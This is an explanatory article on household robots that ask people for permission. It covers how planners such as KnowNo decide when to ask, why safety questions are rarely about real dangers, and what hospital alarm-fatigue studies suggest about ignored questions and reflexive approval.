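# When household robots ask too often: ignored questions, reflexive approval and question budgets

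## Why a household robot asks, and three ways the answer can fail

A household robot does chores such as tidying, fetching and laundry in a private home, among people who aren't trained to operate robots. Designers cannot foresee every situation it will meet, so many designs have the robot stop and ask a person before going on. A *question* here is a robot's request that a person choose, confirm or forbid its next action. Asking works only if somebody reads the question and answers it with some care, and people who have already answered many harmless questions may not do so.

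Suppose a robot is clearing a kitchen worktop on a Sunday evening. Since Monday it has asked its owner about forty questions, such as whether it may throw out half a lemon or put a new pan under the sink, and she has said yes every time. Now it is holding a swollen battery from an old phone, a flat, slightly puffy foil packet that matches nothing in its object catalogue. The only free space is a shelf above the oven, which is still warm, and heat could set the battery alight. The robot asks whether to put the packet there. The owner is on the sofa, and the question appears on her phone in the same grey box as all the others.

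### Why a list of dangers is not enough

Instead of asking, a robot could follow a list of things never to do, and researchers have written such lists. The hazard list in *EMBGuard* (2026), a project on safeguards for robot planners, draws on injury data and safety guidelines. It has seven risk categories and 24 patterns, such as something combustible near a candle or gas flame. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) divides household harm into more than a dozen hazard types, with spills and breakages the most common in its everyday scenarios. The lists differ, but this is only weak evidence that either has gaps, since two lists can cover the same hazards under different headings.

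A better argument is that many dangers come from how objects are arranged. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. Even if the robot has handled lamps and glassware before and keeps its arm well clear of the pitcher, it will drag the pitcher off the table. Nobody would list lamps or pitchers as dangerous objects. A danger like this, which isn't covered by any list or set of rules the robot was given, is an *unlisted hazard*. If the robot can't see where the cord runs, they want it to look from another angle or ask the user before it moves anything.

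The lamp is a thought experiment, but the group also cites physical trials of CORE, a system that infers safety boundaries from camera images. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, the remaining failures happened because CORE misread the scene or drew the boundary in the wrong place. The robot respected the boundaries that CORE drew correctly.

Homes also vary widely, and robots are only starting to cope with that. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes a test of the robotics company Figure's Helix 2.5 system in 30 homes that were new to it. The chores involved beds, towels and scattered toys, and the company reported that the system completed 56% of tasks in full. That result has not been peer reviewed, and none of the three chores involved a hot oven.

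A household robot has other fallbacks besides asking the householder. NEO, a humanoid that 1X sells for the home, will not cook at first, as SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports, and for an unfamiliar job the owner can book a session in which a company employee steers the robot remotely. But blocking a whole activity makes the robot less useful, and remote operation raises privacy worries because the operator can see and hear through the robot, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Asking the person on the sofa takes a few seconds, and she may well know what the foil packet is.

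### How a planner decides to ask

The best-known scheme for this is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. It works roughly like this:

1. The model proposes several possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds a fifth option, E, for anything not on the list.
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
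3. The program drops every option that scores below a threshold. The threshold comes from a set of practice cases (400 in the experiments) with known right answers, and it is set so that the right option survives in at least a chosen share of new cases, say 85%.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to pick.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the robot's model rules out neither, the robot asks which bowl to use. It is right to ask, since the metal one could start a fire. But it asks because two options remain, whether or not either is dangerous. If the model is confidently wrong about the shelf above the oven, only one option remains, and the robot doesn't ask even if that option is dangerous.

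Other triggers also track difficulty. *INSIGHT* (2025), which tests help requests from a robot arm in a toy kitchen, labels the steps the robot performed poorly as the ones where it should have asked. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that turn images and instructions directly into movements, the robot asked most often on the group of tasks where it succeeded least often. A robot with triggers like these may not ask before setting a battery down on a shelf, because that is easy.

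A designer can instead make the robot weigh the possible harm. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) assigns a penalty to each mistake: 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a harmless one, and 1 for asking a needless question. The paper presents these numbers as a stated preference, not a measurement. When the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should act without asking only if it is more than 18/19 (about 95%) sure that the instruction is safe. A robot with accurate estimates will therefore ask when the chance of danger is just over one in nineteen, and at that level the right answer to about eighteen in nineteen of its questions is "go ahead".

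That trade-off makes sense for a single question. But the penalty for a needless question stays at 1 however many came before it, so the calculation leaves out how forty harmless questions affect the answer to the next one.

### Three kinds of question, one grey box

A household robot has at least three different things to ask about:

- **What did you mean?** Someone tells the robot that there is an apple and a bottle of water on the counter, that "it" is rotten, and that it should go. Ren and colleagues used puzzles of this kind.
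- **Which do you prefer?** The instruction is to pour coffee into a mug, and there is a ceramic mug and a glass one.
- **Is this safe?** May this plate go in the microwave? May this packet go above the oven?

The mug example comes from *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions, each paired with a clear version. The team sorts the ambiguous versions by the knowledge needed to resolve them. Personal preference accounts for 42%, common sense for 42.5% and safety for 15.5%. They generated the instructions with language models and checked them by hand, so these shares are not counts from real kitchens. In their view, a good robot asks in every preference case, because nobody can guess another person's taste. On common sense and safety, it should avoid obvious questions, such as whether to wash the salad, about as well as a person would,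 although they find such questions easier to forgive when they concern safety. A robot that followed this advice on these instructions would ask mostly about preferences.

The person being asked may not be able to tell which kind of question it is. KnowNo handles the rotten apple and the metal bowl with the same multiple-choice procedure, and "which bowl?" sounds like a question about preference unless the wording mentions the risk of fire. Derner scripted one sentence for every case: "Could you clarify exactly what you want me to do?" These questions usually go to whoever is at home, and people at home differ in what they know. A guest may not recognise the packet, and a child may not know that the oven was on. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) points out that earlier studies of when robots should ask did not test how people with different knowledge of the scene or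 the robot cope with an identical request.

### Hits, misses and false questions

For safety questions, each action the robot considers falls into one of four boxes.

| | Robot asks | Robot acts without asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Action is dangerous** | Hit | Miss |
| **Action is safe** | False question | Correct silence |

Three measures follow from the table:

- The *hit rate* is the share of truly dangerous situations on which the robot asks: hits divided by hits plus misses.
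- The *false-question rate* is the share of safe situations on which it asks: false questions divided by false questions plus correct silences.
- *Precision* is the share of its safety questions that concern a real danger: hits divided by hits plus false questions.

An engineer testing the robot naturally looks at the hit rate. The owner never sees it, because she doesn't learn about the misses until something burns. Her experience is closer to precision, which can be very low even when the hit rate is excellent, because most of what happens in a kitchen is safe. Her impression will be worse still, because she also gets questions about mugs and lemons, which the table leaves out.

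The table also stops at the moment the robot asks. The question about the battery counts as a hit whatever the owner does next.

### What happens when the answer fails

**The owner ignores the question or answers late.** The robot waits with the packet in its gripper. This is often the safest of the three failures, but it can still cause problems. Tsai and colleagues note that a robot that stops halfway may be holding a load or may have left a process running. Stopping can also do harm. They cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by about 22 degrees and spilled it. A stop that accounted for the liquid took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to about 5 degrees.

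The designer also has to decide how long the robot waits for an answer. In KnowNo's procedure the person either picks an option or halts the robot, and there is no rule for silence. If the designer adds a time limit after which the robot carries on, silence counts as approval. A late answer can also be out of date. If the owner approves the shelf twenty minutes later, someone may have switched the oven back on by then.

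**The owner approves without reading.** This is called *reflexive approval*, or rubber-stamping. The robot then puts the battery above the oven with apparent permission. After forty harmless questions, a quick yes is a reasonable bet because it has been right every time.

Derner assigns a penalty of 2 to asking about an unsafe instruction, with 1 for the question and 1 for the risk that the person insists and the robot gives in. Carrying out an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 20, so the second part implies that the robot gives in one time in twenty. If the owner approves everything and the robot always obeys, the penalty for asking rises to 1 plus 20, or 21, which is slightly worse than the 20 for carrying out the instruction without asking.

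A robot does not have to obey the answer. Derner's program decides again after the reply, and he tested it with a scripted person who answers an unsafe instruction with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." Across six model set-ups, it carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. But it refused outright in 849 of 852 decisions and asked in only three, so the test shows little about what it does when someone approves an unsafe action. Those instructions also broke safety rules or came from someone without authority, and the program had been given the rules. The battery case breaks none of the robot's rules. When a hazard is unlisted, the robot asks because it cannot judge for itself, so it has no grounds for overruling the owner.

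Reflexive approval is worse than it looks because it leaves a misleading record. The log shows that the robot described the action, asked, and received permission. Anyone who reads it after a fire will conclude that the owner knew and agreed, but the log only proves that she pressed a button. If she had ignored the question, the log would at least show that she hadn't answered.

The false record can also affect how the robot behaves later. Ren and colleagues envisage collecting practice cases from the user at home, assuming she gives her true intentions. A careless yes would enter that set as evidence that warm shelves suit foil packets. Their statistical guarantee also holds only if the person helps faithfully, which they list as a limitation. Derner suggests tracking how often people confirm an instruction unchanged after a question, because a rising share would suggest that the robot is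 too cautious. He has not tested this, and the share would also rise if the owner had stopped reading the questions. A manufacturer who responded to the rise by making the robot ask less might remove the question about the battery along with the ones about lemons.

**The owner switches the questions off.** The robot then acts on its best guess. In one of KnowNo's comparison runs, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the model had been told. The arm completed 74% of the tasks when it could ask and 38% when it always took its top-scoring option. The mistakes there were sweets put in the wrong place. In the kitchen, a single switch for all questions would also turn off the question about the battery, though the settings menu would at least show truthfully that the robot isn't consulting anyone.

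### Where the evidence comes from

No published long-term study seems to have followed households living with a robot that asks questions. The robot experiments described so far cannot show any of the three failures, because the people in them are scripted or assumed to help faithfully. Most of what researchers know about people ignoring questions, answering them carelessly or disabling them comes from research on hospital monitor alarms, laboratory studies of people working with automated aids, and research on permission prompts and security warnings in ordinary software. Some shorter studies do test real people with a robot that asks for help.

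Each of these settings differs from a home. A nurse is trained, on duty and responsible for the patient, and has colleagues who may hear the same alarm. A volunteer in a laboratory knows that someone is measuring the responses, usually for an hour or so. Software prompts are probably the closest match to a robot's question on its owner's phone, since they also interrupt untrained people who are busy with something else, but a wrong click usually puts data or money at risk rather than the house.

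## How often robots ask, and how few questions concern a danger

A robot's *help rate* is the share of decisions on which it asks a person. In published tests of robot planners, it ranges from 1% to 100%. It depends heavily on how often the designer wants the robot to be right, how good the robot's language model is, and how vague its instructions are, and much less on danger.

### How a threshold turns into questions

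KnowNo, the multiple-choice scheme described earlier, shows why, because a formula sets its threshold. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so a long sentence tends to score lower than a short one regardless of content. KnowNo avoids this by having the model choose a single letter. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the help rate on one set of simulated tasks rose from 79% to 100%.

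They set the threshold with a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. The designer first picks a tolerable failure rate, written ε, which is 0.15 for a target success rate of 85%. Then:

1. A person labels the right option in each of N practice cases. For 400 single-step cases this took about an hour and a half.
2. For each case, the program subtracts the model's score for the right option from 1. The result, κ, is high when the model gave the right option little support.
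3. The program sorts the N values of κ from lowest to highest and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". Call this value q̂.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂.

In symbols, where f(x, y) is the model's score for option y in situation x and C(x) is the set of options that survive:

q̂ = Quantile(κ₁, …, κ_N ; ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / N)

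C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂ }

With 400 practice cases and an 85% target, 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341, so q̂ is the 341st lowest value. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter setting because the 400 cases they draw may be unrepresentative. With a 99% target, q̂ is the 397th lowest value, and at most three practice cases have a higher one. That threshold depends on the cases the model handled worst, but it applies to every new situation, including the easy ones.

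Suppose a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and its model gives the options these made-up scores: 0.60 for the plastic bowl, 0.25 for the metal bowl, 0.10 for a mug, and almost zero for the rest. If the threshold is 0.30, the robot puts the plastic bowl in without asking. At 0.20 it asks about the two bowls, and at 0.08 it asks about the two bowls and the mug. Only the designer's target differs between these cases, since the kitchen and the model stay the same.

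A weaker model has the same effect. It often gives the right option a low score in the practice cases, so q̂ goes up and the threshold comes down. In an office kitchen, with the target set at 85%, KnowNo asked on 67% of tasks when it used Google's PaLM-2L model. It asked on 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E over A and B. The plans were right about 87% of the time with either model, because the person answered the extra questions.

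How often a robot asks also depends heavily on how vague the instruction is. In simulated tasks with coloured blocks and bowls, none of which could hurt anyone, KnowNo asked on 18% of tasks when the instruction used an unusual name for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. It asked on 69% when the instruction left the position open ("next to") and on 79% when it left the number open ("a few blocks").

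Questions also add up over a job with several steps. When KnowNo's robot arm sorted three pieces of toy food per run, it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of runs, even though the target success rate was only 75%.

### Why the help rate can mislead

A robot should ask when an instruction really is unclear, so a low help rate isn't necessarily good. Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, proposed measures that separate useful questions from needless ones:

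- The *over-ask rate* is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot asks anyway.
- The *over-step rate* is the share of wrong choices among the tasks on which the robot is certain.
- The *unsafe rate* is the share of all tasks on which the robot is certain and its chosen action is unsafe.

They also developed a way to cut needless questions. For each of 400 example tasks, a person marks the valid options and a language model writes an explanation of why they are valid. For each new instruction, the program adds the three most similar examples to the prompt. The model then explains what is unclear or unsafe before it chooses. A designer can combine this method with a calibrated threshold like KnowNo's, or let the model name the valid options directly.

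The main test had 400 calibration tasks and 200 test tasks, with an 85% target for the calibrated methods. The figures are dated, since the language model was a late-2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, but they still illustrate well what can't be seen from a help rate alone.

| Method | Help rate | Over-ask rate | Over-step rate | Unsafe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KnowNo | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 1.0% |
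| Introspective planning, calibrated | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 1.5% |
| Introspective planning, no calibration | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.5% |

The calibrated version has a modestly better help rate than KnowNo. The over-ask rate improved much more, with needless questions falling from half of the clear tasks to about one in sixteen. The uncalibrated version lacks a statistical guarantee and asked more often than the calibrated one, but it did better on every other measure in the table.

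The calibrated version of the new method had a lower over-step rate than KnowNo because it correctly acted without asking on more tasks, while making about as many mistakes. KnowNo acted without asking on 22.5% of the 200 tasks, or 45, and got 35.3% of those wrong, which is roughly 16 mistakes. The calibrated version acted without asking on 74 tasks and got 21.6% of them wrong, which is also 16. The unsafe rates of 1.0% and 1.5% correspond to two and three tasks, too few to tell which method is safer.

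A robot that rarely asks can do much worse than one that asks often. Liang and colleagues ran the same test with the weaker GPT-3.5 and included Auto-CoT, a method that generates its worked examples automatically, without human feedback. Auto-CoT had the lowest help rate, 38%, and almost never asked needlessly. But about three quarters of the actions it took without asking were wrong, and its unsafe rate was the highest of all at 7%. KnowNo, also using GPT-3.5, asked on 94% of the tasks and on 88.5% of the clear ones, with an unsafe rate of 0.5%. A robot that asks permission for nearly everything will rarely do something unsafe on its own initiative, but whoever answers then has to spot the danger.

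Help rates also depend on the mix of instructions in the test. The uncalibrated version with GPT-4 Turbo asked for help on 1% of 200 unambiguous instructions and 90.5% of 200 ambiguous ones. KnowNo asked on 36.5% and 85.5%. If most instructions in a home are routine, the uncalibrated version would rarely ask about them, while KnowNo would still ask about more than a third.

A robot can also ask at the right moment but offer the wrong choices. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a robot told to bring a soda offers Coke, Sprite or an apple. The apple is harmless, but sometimes the extra option is unsafe. In a separate test on safety-critical scenarios, 64% of KnowNo's sets of surviving options included something unsafe, compared with 6% for the uncalibrated version of introspective planning. KnowNo asked in 78% of those scenarios, so in at least 42% of them it asked a question that had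 an unsafe option among the answers, and such a question may still count as a hit.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some later systems ask much less often, though in narrower tasks, and they don't all count the same thing.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) changes how the model is trained. Ordinary fine-tuning, or extra training on examples of the task, raises the score of the right action. *CoFineLLM* adds a penalty when both the right action and its strongest rival clear the threshold, because the robot then asks even though it already has the right answer. The program recalculates the threshold periodically as training changes the model.

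They tested this with a small model in a simulated grid world, with missions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". Before any fine-tuning, the model needed help at every step. With a 95% target, ordinary fine-tuning brought this down to 12.7% of steps and the new training to 9.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the task at all. The same trained model behaved very differently at different targets:

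| Target success rate | Steps with a question | Missions with no question | Missions planned correctly, with help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% | 97.6% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 99.0% |

Between the first row and the last, the failure rate drops from 3% to 1%, but the user gets about thirteen times as many questions. Questions can also feel frequent to a user when the rate per step is low. In the 95% row, the robot asked at fewer than one step in ten, yet half of the missions involved at least one question.

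Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, studied robots that may understand an instruction but be unable to carry it out. Their system samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and describes the outcomes in words. A model that handles text and images compares these descriptions with the instruction. The robot then acts or asks by the same rule as KnowNo, except that if the only option left is "none of the above", it asks a person to take over the controls.

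The physical tests involved putting a cup in one of two bins and fitting a block into one of two holes. The target was 85%, with 80 calibration samples and 40 test samples. The human intervention rate was 6% for the cup and 5% for the block, compared with 16% and 26% for a method that asks for help when several copies of the control model disagree. These rates aren't directly comparable with KnowNo's 67%, because Yuan and colleagues divide the number of steps on which a person intervenes by the length of the whole movement, and count a spoken question as one step. This measures effort reasonably well but gives little indication of how often someone is interrupted.

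In one study, having a model reason step by step before scoring the options could lead it to treat nearly every case as ambiguous and ask questions close to 100% of the time. In introspective planning, written reasoning was associated with far fewer needless questions. One likely reason is that the planner could draw on similar examples with human-approved answers.

The highest recent rates come from *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Its system estimates how far the robot's planned movement is from what an expert would do, and asks when the gap looks too large. To set the threshold, the program tries many candidates on practice runs, keeps those with few enough failures to pass a statistical test, and picks the one that leads to the fewest questions. Across three robot models, the average ask rates were 20.8%, 33.3% and 49.0%, and rates for single groups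 of tasks ranged from 14.4% to 66.3%. The model that asked on 49.0% of decisions performed best without help and had the highest targets, so its ask rate is not a sign of weakness.

In the same experiments, the timing of requests mattered. That model's average success was 62.8% without help. When it asked for help on 49.0% of decisions, average success rose to 65.5% if the moments were random and to 72.0% if the system chose them. The experiments took place in simulation, and the "expert" was another trained program that supplied the next movement. A person at home in that role would be steering the robot about half the time.

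None of these three experiments set out to measure whether the robot asks about hazards, and none measured how people react to repeated questions.

### How many of the questions are about danger?

The kitchen tests of KnowNo give a rough upper limit on the share of a robot's questions that concern a danger. Ren and colleagues drew the instructions evenly from seven types, one of which they labelled "unsafe", so about 14% of the tasks were unsafe. The robot asked on 67% of all tasks. Even if it asked on every unsafe task, these would account for only about 21% of its questions (0.14 divided by 0.67). The designers included the unsafe tasks deliberately, and such tasks are probably rarer in real kitchens.

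To see what happens when danger is rare, consider a household with these inputs, which are illustrative and not measured:

- The robot makes 100 decisions a day.
- One decision in 2,000 is dangerous.
- The hit rate is 90%, so the robot asks about nine in ten of the dangerous decisions.
- The false-question rate is 5%, so it also asks about one in twenty of the safe ones.

Over 20 days the robot makes 2,000 decisions. One is dangerous, and the robot has a 90% chance of asking about it. The other 1,999 are safe, and it asks about 5% of those, or roughly 100. So the owner gets about five questions a day, but only about one in 112 concerns a danger, or roughly one every three weeks.

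Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once you have seen its effect, leads to the same result. Write p for the share of decisions that are dangerous, h for the hit rate and f for the false-question rate. A randomly chosen decision is both dangerous and asked about with probability h × p. It is safe but asked about anyway with probability f × (1 − p). Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

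precision = h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

= 0.9 × 0.0005 / (0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.9995)

= 0.00045 / 0.050425

≈ 0.0089, or about 1 in 112

With 1,999 safe decisions for every dangerous one, even a small error rate on the safe ones swamps the hits. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change from the example | Questions a day | Share about a real danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
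| None | 5.0 | 1 in 112 |
| Hit rate 100% instead of 90% | 5.0 | 1 in 101 |
| Hit rate 30% instead of 90% | 5.0 | 1 in 334 |
| Danger in 1 of 20,000 decisions | 5.0 | 1 in 1,112 |
| False-question rate 0.5% instead of 5% | 0.5 | 1 in 12 |

Cutting the false-question rate to a tenth of its original value makes a large difference to the owner, while a perfect hit rate barely changes her experience. With the lower false-question rate, she gets about one question every two days, and one in 12 concerns a danger. For half of the questions to concern a danger, the rate would have to fall to about 0.045%, or one needless question in roughly 2,200 safe decisions.

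Most of the systems above ask when a task is unclear or difficult, so a 90% hit rate may be too high for unlisted hazards. The table also includes a 30% row for this reason.

The 5% may also be too low. These studies report no false-question rate to compare it with, and an over-ask rate isn't quite the same thing because it covers clear tasks rather than safe ones. But if a robot asked about safe decisions as often as KnowNo asked about clear tasks in the GPT-4 Turbo test, the owner would get 51 questions a day, and about one in 1,140 would concern a danger.

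The calculation so far covers only safety questions. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the robot also asks three questions a day about preferences and unclear instructions, all in the same grey box. In the original example, the share of all questions that concern a danger falls from one in 112 to about one in 179. With the better detector, it falls from one in 12 to about one in 79. The owner therefore sees little of the benefit of the better detector, because most of the questions she answers are now about preferences and unclear instructions.

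Calibration doesn't solve this, because its guarantees hold only for situations like those in the calibration data. Only 0.05% of the example household's decisions are dangerous, so if a manufacturer collected 400 practice decisions there at random, there would be an 82% chance that none of them was dangerous (0.9995 to the power of 400). The guarantee is also an average over all decisions, so a robot could get every dangerous one wrong and still meet a 99.9% target.

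## Ignored and late responses: what hospital alarm research found

In the example household, one safety question in 112 concerned a danger. The share of monitor alarms that required action was even lower on one children's ward in Philadelphia, at 50 of 11,745, or about one in 235, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017).

*Alarm fatigue* means that people respond to alarms more slowly, more weakly or not at all after many alarms that needed no action. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a desensitisation of staff, which is one of several possible causes of slow responses.

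### How a monitor raises an alarm

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied an intensive care unit for newborns in the Netherlands. An alarm for low oxygen worked like this there:

1. A sensor measures how much oxygen the baby's blood is carrying, and the monitor averages the readings over 10 seconds.
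2. The monitor compares the average with two limits, 85% and 80%.
3. If the value drops below a limit and stays there for 10 seconds, the monitor raises an alarm.
4. Below 85% the alarm is yellow, and it appears at the bedside and the central nursing station. Below 80% it is red, and it also goes to the handheld devices that nurses carry.

Choosing a higher limit or a shorter delay catches real trouble sooner, but it also catches many dips in oxygen that would have ended on their own. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 94% of one unit's oxygen alarms were yellow, and that 67% of the yellow ones stopped without anyone silencing them, some perhaps because a nurse had already stepped in. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*.

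A 30-second delay would presumably have silenced most of the Kenyan alarms. But Joshi and colleagues cite research that links low-oxygen episodes of more than 60 seconds in very premature babies to later death or disability. With the delay, a nurse would hear no alarm for the first 30 seconds of such an episode.

### False alarms, and true alarms that need no action

A false alarm comes from a wrong measurement, for instance when a child kicks and the sensor shifts. A *non-actionable alarm* is any alarm that calls for no intervention, which includes all false alarms and many accurate ones.

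Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, measured separately how many alarms were accurate and how many were actionable, meaning they needed a response. They filmed 40 sessions at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and a research assistant and then a doctor judged the alarms from the video. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms about a patient's condition were accurate, but only 12.9% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 38.9% were accurate and 1.0% were actionable. Of the heart-rate alarms in intensive care, 95.4% were accurate but only 1.0% were actionable.

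Even sensors that made no measurement errors would have eliminated only about a quarter of the intensive care alarms, and roughly five in six of the remaining alarms would still have needed no action.

The often-repeated claim that 80% to 99% of monitor alarms need no action doesn't come from any single study. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) covers 24 observational studies, 19 of which report the share of alarms that were actionable or a similar measure. The non-actionable share is between 80% and 99% in 13 of those 19 studies, below that range in four (the lowest is 64%) and above it in two. The lower end of the range matches Gross's 2011 study of an adult ward, and the upper end matches the Philadelphia children's ward. The reviewers declined to calculate an average because the studies' methods differed too much.

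Writers also use the figure to mean different things. Lu, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, write that 85% to 99% of alarms require no clinical intervention. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, give a similar range, 86% to 99.5%, for *false* alarms. The distinction matters because in the Philadelphia intensive care rooms, about 24% of alarms were false, while 87% needed no action.

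Much of the spread between studies comes from what the researchers counted. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) had nurse scientists label 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from intensive care, but the 0.3% that the 2016 review gives for this study covers only the 3,861 alarms for one dangerous rhythm. Leaving out equipment alarms can also change the percentage greatly. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, 71.5% of 6,571 alarms were for problems with the monitor itself, such as a lead that had come off.

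The definition of "actionable" can also hide the most important cases. Klopfenstein and colleagues count an alarm as actionable if staff responded with an intervention, such as changing a drug dose, so an emergency that everyone ignored would count as non-actionable. Bonafide and colleagues also included alarms that staff should have acted on but missed or misread.

### How quickly nurses respond

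In the 2015 Philadelphia study, the median response time to potentially critical alarms that went off while no clinician was in the room was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. Response time ran from the start of the alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a window or door.

Bonafide and colleagues then grouped the alarms by the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient's equipment in the previous two hours. All times in the table are in minutes.

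| Non-actionable alarms in the last two hours | Intensive care: time to answer half | Intensive care: time to answer three quarters | Ward: time to answer half | Ward: time to answer three quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, the whole distribution of response times shifted. On the ward, the median hardly changed, and the big difference was among the slowest responses. The bottom row is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. Because the study included only 36 nurses, the team could not adjust for how busy the nurse was or how ill the child was, and they called the work exploratory.

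A larger study from the same group did adjust for such things. As the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* describes, it used 551 hours of video from one unit, with 38 nurses and 100 patients. Healio gives an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes and these contrasts:

| Circumstance | Median response | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
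| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with a year or more |
| Patient is on the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min if not |
| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if not |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

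This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to the response time. Nurses responded to actionable alarms in less than a minute on average, according to the hospital's summary. That average comes from a small number of events, because the study had only 50 actionable alarms and measured response times only for alarms that went off while the nurse was outside the room.

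Joshi and colleagues studied which alarms nurses choose to answer. Over 2,369 hours, ten babies' monitors and ventilators produced 5,967 red alarms. When an alarm sounded while the nurse was out of the room, she entered within 90 seconds 26% of the time. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses responded faster to unstable babies and more slowly to babies with chronic illnesses. The odds of a response were 47% higher for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen.

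The 26% is less worrying given how short the alarms were. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, so many ended before a nurse could have walked down the corridor. In a questionnaire, nurses on the unit reported checking their handheld device before deciding what to do, and only 23% reported going straight to the room. If a nurse checked the device and correctly judged that the baby was fine, the data would still record a non-response.

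### Dulled attention or sensible sorting?

One explanation for the slow responses is that repetition reduces attention, so a nurse who has heard eighty harmless alarms reacts more slowly to the next one, whatever it is. Laboratory experiments with frequent false alarms have produced this kind of slowing. The other explanation is that nurses triage alarms. They use what they know about their patients to roughly guess how likely an alarm is to matter, and leave the unlikely ones until they have finished what they are doing.

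An intensive care nurse could hardly answer every alarm. Sowan and colleagues put the load at 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. A nurse with two patients at the top of that range would face about 33 alarms an hour. If each took two minutes to check (an assumed figure), an hour's alarms would take about 67 minutes.

The 2015 result fits both explanations because Bonafide and colleagues counted earlier alarms from the *same* patient. A nurse who had seen eighty harmless alarms from one child had good reason to expect the next to be harmless too, but she might still have responded immediately to an alarm from the child next door.

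The 2017 results look more like triage. Nurses responded much faster to a lethal rhythm, and faster to a patient who had already needed help, while recent exposure to harmless alarms had no measurable effect on their speed. Bonafide's group concluded that nurses use rules of thumb to judge whether an alarm is life-threatening. Interviews suggest the same. Lu and colleagues spoke to 15 intensive care nurses in Taiwan, who described rushing to red alarms and widening the alarm limits for stable patients. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026), most of the nurses said their speed depends on what the alarm could lead to.

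Some findings are harder to explain as good triage. In the 2017 study, responses got a little slower with each hour of the shift. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* attributes this to chronic alarm fatigue, though ordinary tiredness or a backlog of other work would have the same effect. In the Dutch unit, the odds of a response to a ventilator alarm were about a third of those for a low oxygen alarm, even though ventilator alarms included those for a disconnected breathing circuit. New nurses responded faster, which could mean that experienced nurses have learned to sort alarms or that they have stopped noticing them.

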